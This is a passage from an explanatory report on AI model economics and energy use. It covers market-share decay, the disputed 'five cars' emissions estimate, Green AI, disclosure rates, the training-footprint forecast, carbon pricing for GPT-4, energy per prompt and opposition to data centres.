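The calculation also assumes that all spending responds to customers' demand for tokens, which is only partly true. Less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Developers pay for most of the rest hoping to sell better models later, and they are motivated by competition as well as price.

Models quickly lose market share to newer competitors. Zhang and colleagues found that the median frontier model loses half of its share of OpenRouter's revenue within about twelve weeks of its launch period, and 96% within a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held more than 80% of the marketplace's paid revenue in early 2025, but lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release, without any change in price. Some customers, particularly large companies with long contracts, keep using old models for longer, but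 they are mostly absent from the data.

Developers appear to keep customers much more effectively by improving their models than by cutting prices. Zhang and colleagues estimate that halving a model's price multiplies its use relative to rivals by about 1.6, while a one-standard-deviation advantage in capability multiplies it by about 15. A company therefore has a strong reason to spend money on its next model, whether that money was saved through a more efficient design or came from investors.

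## Has concern about energy and climate changed model design?

Every chip that a developer adds for its next model needs electricity, which can affect the model's design in three ways. Electricity costs money. The supply is physically limited, because a phone's battery holds only so much energy and a power line can carry only so much to a data centre. Generating electricity also harms other people through greenhouse gases, air pollution and water use.

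Developers have to pay for electricity and stay within power limits whether or not they care about the climate. Climate harm affects a design only if conscience, customers or the law gives the developer a reason to avoid it. Designs that save electricity nearly always save money too, so the clearest evidence of environmental concern would be a developer accepting a more expensive or weaker model because it pollutes less.

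Electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, added up the computing they had used to develop one of their own language-processing models over about six months. The 239,942 hours of chip time would have cost $103,000 to $350,000 to rent. The electricity cost $9,870, or 3 to 10% of that. But chips that draw more power also cost more to own. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, reported a correlation of 0.99 between the rated power of Google's AI chips and their lifetime cost, though across only four generations of chip. An engineer who cuts chip time to save money therefore usually cuts energy use too, without trying to.

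### What the "five cars" figure measured

Strubell and her co-authors also produced the best-known figure about AI and the climate. They estimated that one project emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with 126,000 pounds for an average American car over its lifetime, including fuel. Many news reports then claimed that training an AI model pollutes as much as five cars.

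The figure was an estimate for a neural architecture search, in which a program tries thousands of designs, as Google's did for MnasNet. This search had produced the Evolved Transformer, a variant of the Transformer for translation. Strubell and colleagues estimated its energy use from published details:

1. Google had reported 979 million training steps for the whole search.
2. The larger of the original Transformers had taken 84 hours on eight Nvidia chips for 300,000 steps. At that speed, the search would take about 274,000 hours.
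3. The eight chips and their server drew 1,515 watts, and an average data centre used another 58% for cooling and other overheads. That gives 274,120 × 1.515 × 1.58 ≈ 656,000 kilowatt-hours.
4. At the American average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the total is about 626,000 pounds.

By the same method, training that Transformer once emitted 192 pounds, about 3,300 times less.

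Patterson and his co-authors at Google, who could check what had happened, put the search's emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the estimate. Most of the error was in the second step of the estimate. The search had trained small models on a reduced version of the task, so counting every training step as a step of the full-size model made the estimated computation 18.7 times too large. Google's own chips and efficient data centre explain most of the remaining factor of about five. Outsiders could not have known the energy use because Google had not published it.

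Patterson and colleagues estimate that using the Evolved Transformer for a single later model, the chatbot Meena, avoided 48.5 tonnes of emissions, 15 times as much as the search had produced.

Both the misreading and the correction are poor guides to today's models. *ML-EcoLyzer* (2025) still attributes the 284 tonnes to BERT-large, a Google language model, but Strubell and colleagues' only BERT estimate was for the smaller BERT-base, at 1,438 pounds (about 0.65 tonnes). In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) point out that developers of large models now report much more than 284 tonnes. Google reported 1,248 tonnes for its Gemma models, and Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, 40 times the disputed estimate.

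### Green AI

A month after Strubell's paper, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, gave the concern a name and a programme. They called research that buys better results with massive computation "Red AI", and wrote its cost as

cost of a result ∝ E × D × H

where E is the cost of processing one example, D the number of training examples and H the number of experiments. They wanted conferences to judge papers on efficiency as well as accuracy, partly for the environment and partly so that a student with a laptop could still do good research.

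"Green AI" sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences and recorded what each claimed as its main contribution. Accuracy was the target of 90% of the sampled papers from the language conference ACL, 80% from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and 75% from the vision conference CVPR. The paper acknowledged that much work on efficient networks already existed, but described it as "generally not motivated by being green". That work usually aimed to process images quickly enough for self-driving cars or to fit networks onto phones.

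Schwartz and colleagues proposed measuring efficiency in arithmetic operations instead of emissions, because emissions depend on the local power supply and cannot be compared between laboratories. Patterson's team later objected that operation counts are a poor guide to energy use, citing an automated search that had found faster models doing 2.4 times as many operations. Whichever measure a conference chose, it would mostly reward designs that are also cheap to run, so its effect on design would be hard to distinguish from that of an ordinary budget.

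### How often developers report energy use

Developers can compete to be green only if they publish environmental figures, and they have never published many. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) recounts that in 2020 Peter Henderson and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS 2019. Luccioni and her co-authors examined 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025, and the 20 most used models on the OpenRouter marketplace.

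| Sample | Energy or emissions reported |
|---|---|
| 100 papers from NeurIPS 2019 | 1 gave some energy figure, none gave emissions |
| Notable models, 2010 to 2018 | none |
| Notable models, 2022 (the peak year) | 10% |
| 20 most used models on OpenRouter, May 2025 | 1 (Llama 3.3 70B) |

Environmental reporting rose after Strubell's paper but fell after 2022, when ChatGPT turned language models into commercial products and developers became more secretive. In May 2025, models with no environmental disclosure handled 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter. *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (Castaño, 2023) found that the proportion reporting emissions had stalled among the smaller developers who share models on Hugging Face.

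Some companies have stopped publishing figures they used to give. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy and emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs was still among the three most open of the 13 companies scored. In October 2026, *Beyond State-of-the-Art* still asked researchers to report the carbon emissions of their work, as Patterson and his co-authors had done in 2021.

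### The forecast that training's footprint would shrink

In 2022 Google's researchers made an optimistic prediction. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, listed four practices and the factor by which each cuts energy or emissions:

| Practice | Saving |
|---|---|
| Choose an efficient model, such as a mixture of experts | 5 to 10× |
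| Use chips built for machine learning | 2 to 5× |
| Use large cloud data centres | 1.4 to 2× |
| Train where the electricity is clean | 5 to 10× |

"The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink" (2022) recommended efficient model architectures, processors designed for machine learning, efficient cloud data centers, and locations with clean electricity. The first three together cut energy use by a factor of 14 to 100, and all four cut emissions by a factor of 70 to 1,000. In the paper's main example, matching the quality of the 2017 Transformer four years later took 83 times less energy and caused 747 times fewer emissions. Training's total carbon footprint was predicted to level off and then shrink before 2030 if the whole field adopted these practices.

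Patterson and colleagues also measured Google's energy use during one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Machine learning accounted for 10 to 15% each time. This is weaker support than it looks, because Google's total electricity use rose 26% from 2019 to 2020, from 12.2 to 15.4 terawatt-hours. A steady share means that machine learning's energy use also grew by roughly 26%. The researchers acknowledged that budgets, as well as better technology, might have limited the growth to that rate.

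So far the forecast has been wrong about the total and right about fixed tasks. Morand and colleagues found that the energy and emissions of training kept rising exponentially until 2025. The figures that Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives*, collected for individual models show where the growth came from:

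| Model | Year | Training emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 552 |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 539 |
| Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) | 2024 | 2,290 |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 2024 | 8,930 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | about 545 |

Training DeepSeek-V3 caused about the same emissions as training GPT-3 and produced a far better model, which is the kind of progress the forecast relied on. But Meta's training emissions rose almost 17-fold between Llama 2 and the largest Llama 3.1. An earlier survey, *Counting Carbon* (2023), covered 95 models from nine years and found no consistent rise in emissions within individual tasks. Emissions from machine translation had peaked in 2019. Efficiency gains hold emissions down when the task stays the same, but developers kept taking on harder tasks.

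Patterson's team made the forecast conditional on everyone adopting all four practices, and the decade is not over. But incomplete adoption does not easily explain why the total has kept rising, since leading developers did turn to specialised chips, very large data centres and, in many cases, mixtures of experts.

The companies' overall emissions have also risen. Google's were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, according to *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025). *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) puts Google's increase at 54%, and Microsoft's at 23.4% since 2020. Both companies had set climate targets for 2030. These totals cover everything the companies do, so AI is responsible for only part of the increase.

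### Looking for a model designed to cut emissions

The Green AI literature and Google's and Meta's accounts of their own savings contain no example of a developer choosing the architecture of a widely used model to reduce emissions rather than cost. One may still exist, since companies seldom publish their reasons, but people who campaign for greener AI would have every reason to point to it.

The models that come closest to showing such a change also have other explanations. GLaM's designers cited energy, but their mixture of experts also needed less chip time than a comparable dense model. The Evolved Transformer saved energy, but Google's researchers had presented it as a new record in translation. In 2021, Patterson and his co-authors gave a "business rationale" alongside the environmental one for each improvement they described: training faster saves researchers' time, better chips give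 more computing per dollar, and efficient data centres have lower bills.

Concern about emissions has affected where developers train models. After reading drafts of the 2021 paper, some of its authors' colleagues at Google moved the training of a large language model to a data centre with a smaller carbon footprint. This is the clearest recorded case of climate concern changing a decision about a model, but it did not change the model's design.

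Location can matter more than energy use. Two models of almost the same size, Meta's OPT and the publicly funded BLOOM, make a good comparison, using the figures that Rottenberg and colleagues reproduce:

| | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 175 | 176 |
| Training energy (MWh) | 324 | 433 |
| Grams of CO₂ equivalent per kWh | 231 | 57 |
| Emissions before data-centre overhead (tonnes) | 70 | 25 |

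Training BLOOM used a third more energy than training OPT but caused only about a third of the carbon emissions, because BLOOM was trained on French electricity, most of which is nuclear.

Two computational linguistics conferences, EACL and NAACL, opened "Efficient and Green" tracks in 2021 to encourage greener designs. These tracks can help efficiency researchers publish, but nobody has traced a widely used model back to one.

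### What a carbon price would add to GPT-4's bill

Economists' usual remedy for pollution is to put a price on it. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a useful example because Morand and colleagues estimated both its chip time and its footprint. They put training at 57 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips, 32.8 gigawatt-hours of electricity and 15,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. About 3,300 of those tonnes came from making the hardware. At the same illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour as before, the costs are:

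| | Quantity | Price | Cost | Relative to chip rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rent | 57 million hours | $2 an hour | $114 million | 100% |
| Electricity | 32.8 GWh | 6 cents per kWh | $2.0 million | 1.7% |
| Emissions | 15,000 tonnes | $100 a tonne | $1.5 million | 1.3% |

The rent already includes electricity, but the carbon charge would be added to it. The total is consistent with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's 2023 remark that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. The A100 was an older chip, and if it rented for $1 an hour, the rent would be $57 million and the carbon charge 2.6% of that.

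A carbon price of $100 a tonne would therefore raise the cost of training by one to three percent. To raise it by 10%, the carbon price would have to be about $760 a tonne at the higher rent. At $100 a tonne, an architecture that needs half the arithmetic would save $57 million in rent and $0.75 million in carbon charges. The rent saving is 76 times as large, so the carbon price would add little incentive to look for such designs.

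A carbon price could change where companies train their models. Morand and colleagues estimated that the electricity used to train GPT-4 emitted about 0.37 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a price of $100 a tonne would add 3.7 cents per kilowatt-hour to electricity that costs 6 cents. On one of the world's cleanest grids, which emits 20 grams per kilowatt-hour, it would add 0.2 cents. Moving the training run there would avoid about $1.15 million in carbon charges without changing the model.

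OpenAI has not published GPT-4's footprint, so estimates vary widely. Rottenberg and colleagues cite 7,200 megawatt-hours of electricity and 3,088 tonnes of emissions, while Raza and colleagues give a range of 4,240 to 18,870 tonnes. Even at the highest estimate, a carbon charge of about $100 a tonne would come to only $1.9 million.

### Energy per prompt

Most large services now use more energy answering requests than training models, so the energy used by a single request matters more than the footprint of a single training run. For years the usual estimate for a ChatGPT request was 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues traced it to Google's 2009 figure for the energy used by a search, combined with a remark by John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, comparing the cost of a chatbot exchange with that of a search. Of 100 news articles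 they checked, 53 repeated the estimate.

Google published its own measurement in August 2025. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May of that year. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, the ordinary processors and memory beside them 0.06, machines on standby for busy periods 0.02, and cooling and other overheads 0.02. The total would have been 0.10 watt-hours if they had counted only busy AI chips in the most efficient data centres, as many earlier studies had in effect done.

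The median prompt's energy use had fallen 33-fold in a year, so it must have been about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. The likely causes they list include mixture of experts, cheaper forms of attention, arithmetic with fewer bits, and distillation into small models such as Gemini Flash. These techniques also cut costs. Emissions from making the hardware, divided among the prompts it serves, fell 36-fold because each prompt needed less machine time. Energy and machine time fell by similar factors, as one would expect if engineers were trying to get more work out of each chip.

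Using the median makes the result look somewhat better. Google ranks its models by their average energy per prompt and reports the figure for the model that handles the middle prompt. If a small model answers more than half of the prompts, the large model's energy use does not affect the figure. Moving most users to a smaller model could therefore account for part of the 33-fold fall. The figure also leaves out training and prompts that involve images or video.

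A carbon price would matter even less for answering prompts than for training. Google reports emissions of 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per median prompt. At $100 a tonne, the carbon charge for a million such prompts would be $3, while their electricity would cost about $14 at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Google's emissions figure is reduced to account for the clean electricity it buys. Using the average emissions of the grids that supply it, the charge would be about $9.

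### Total electricity use

Google's total electricity use was about 32 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to its 2025 environmental report, roughly double the 15.4 of 2020. By Google's accounting, emissions from its purchased electricity fell between 2023 and 2024 because it bought more clean power.

Ordinary chat accounts for little of the growth. A billion Gemini prompts a day at the median of 0.24 watt-hours would use 88 gigawatt-hours a year, or 0.3% of Google's total electricity use. Even if the average prompt used ten times the median, the share would be under 3%. The rest goes to Google's other work, including search, video, cloud customers and training new models.

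The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the world's data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the global total. That is twice the 205 terawatt-hours that Masanet and colleagues estimated for 2018, though the methods differ. The agency expected use to reach 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, growing about 15% a year, and attributed most of the increase to AI. It expected gas and coal to supply about half of data centres' electricity in the near term. These estimates cover every kind of computing, and Rottenberg and colleagues note that studies disagree widely about AI's share.

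ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to OpenAI, and Altman has said the average message uses 0.34 watt-hours, without explaining what that includes. That comes to about 310 gigawatt-hours a year, less than 0.1% of the world total. Raza and colleagues cite estimates of 53 to 76 terawatt-hours for AI servers in the United States alone in 2024, about 200 times as much. Either text chat is a small part of what AI servers do, or the average message uses far more energy than Altman's figure.

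### Disclosure rules, power grids and local votes

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that mentions the energy use of individual models. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption, which they can estimate from the compute they used. They must give this document to regulators on request but do not have to publish it. The Act does not limit energy consumption, so a developer can comply with any architecture.

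Disclosure could still have an indirect effect if customers or regulators began to compare models, but there is little sign of that yet. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the Act's voluntary code of practice were slightly more open than others, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as their usage policies. *How can AI accelerate the green transition?* (2026) describes ambitious international regulation as unrealistic for now and favors labels and voluntary coalitions.

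A power shortage puts much more pressure on companies than the price of power does. By Morand and colleagues' figures, GPT-4's training used 0.58 kilowatt-hours for each hour of chip time. At $2 per chip-hour, each kilowatt-hour supported about $3.50 of computing, 58 times the cost of the electricity. A company that has chips but cannot get power for them loses that much computing for every kilowatt-hour it lacks, so it has good reason to look for models that do more with the same energy.

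Grid capacity already limits building in some places. Data centres use about 20% of Ireland's electricity, and Rottenberg and colleagues say congestion on the Belgian grid is slowing industry's switch to electric power. Almost half of US data-centre capacity is in five regions.

Local opposition can turn environmental concern into a limit of this kind. On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local measures across ten states, by CNBC's count, as reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026) lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among the opponents' reasons.

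A data centre's neighbours and climate campaigners may want different things, because a low-carbon site can still use a lot of water. In 2021, Patterson and colleagues used Google's data centre in Council Bluffs, Iowa, as their example of a low-carbon site because of the state's wind power. It used about 4.9 billion litres of drinking water in 2024, which Raza and colleagues say was among the highest totals for the company's data centres.

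A company that loses a vote can build elsewhere, generate its own power, buy chips that do more per watt or serve smaller models. Only serving smaller models changes model design, and a company short of chips would do the same. To tell a shortage of energy from a shortage of chips, one would have to find a developer that had spare chips and still chose a design that uses more chip time to save energy, such as a model that splits easily across many chips running at lower speed. No developer has described such a choice. The votes of November 2026 are too recent to have influenced any model now in use.
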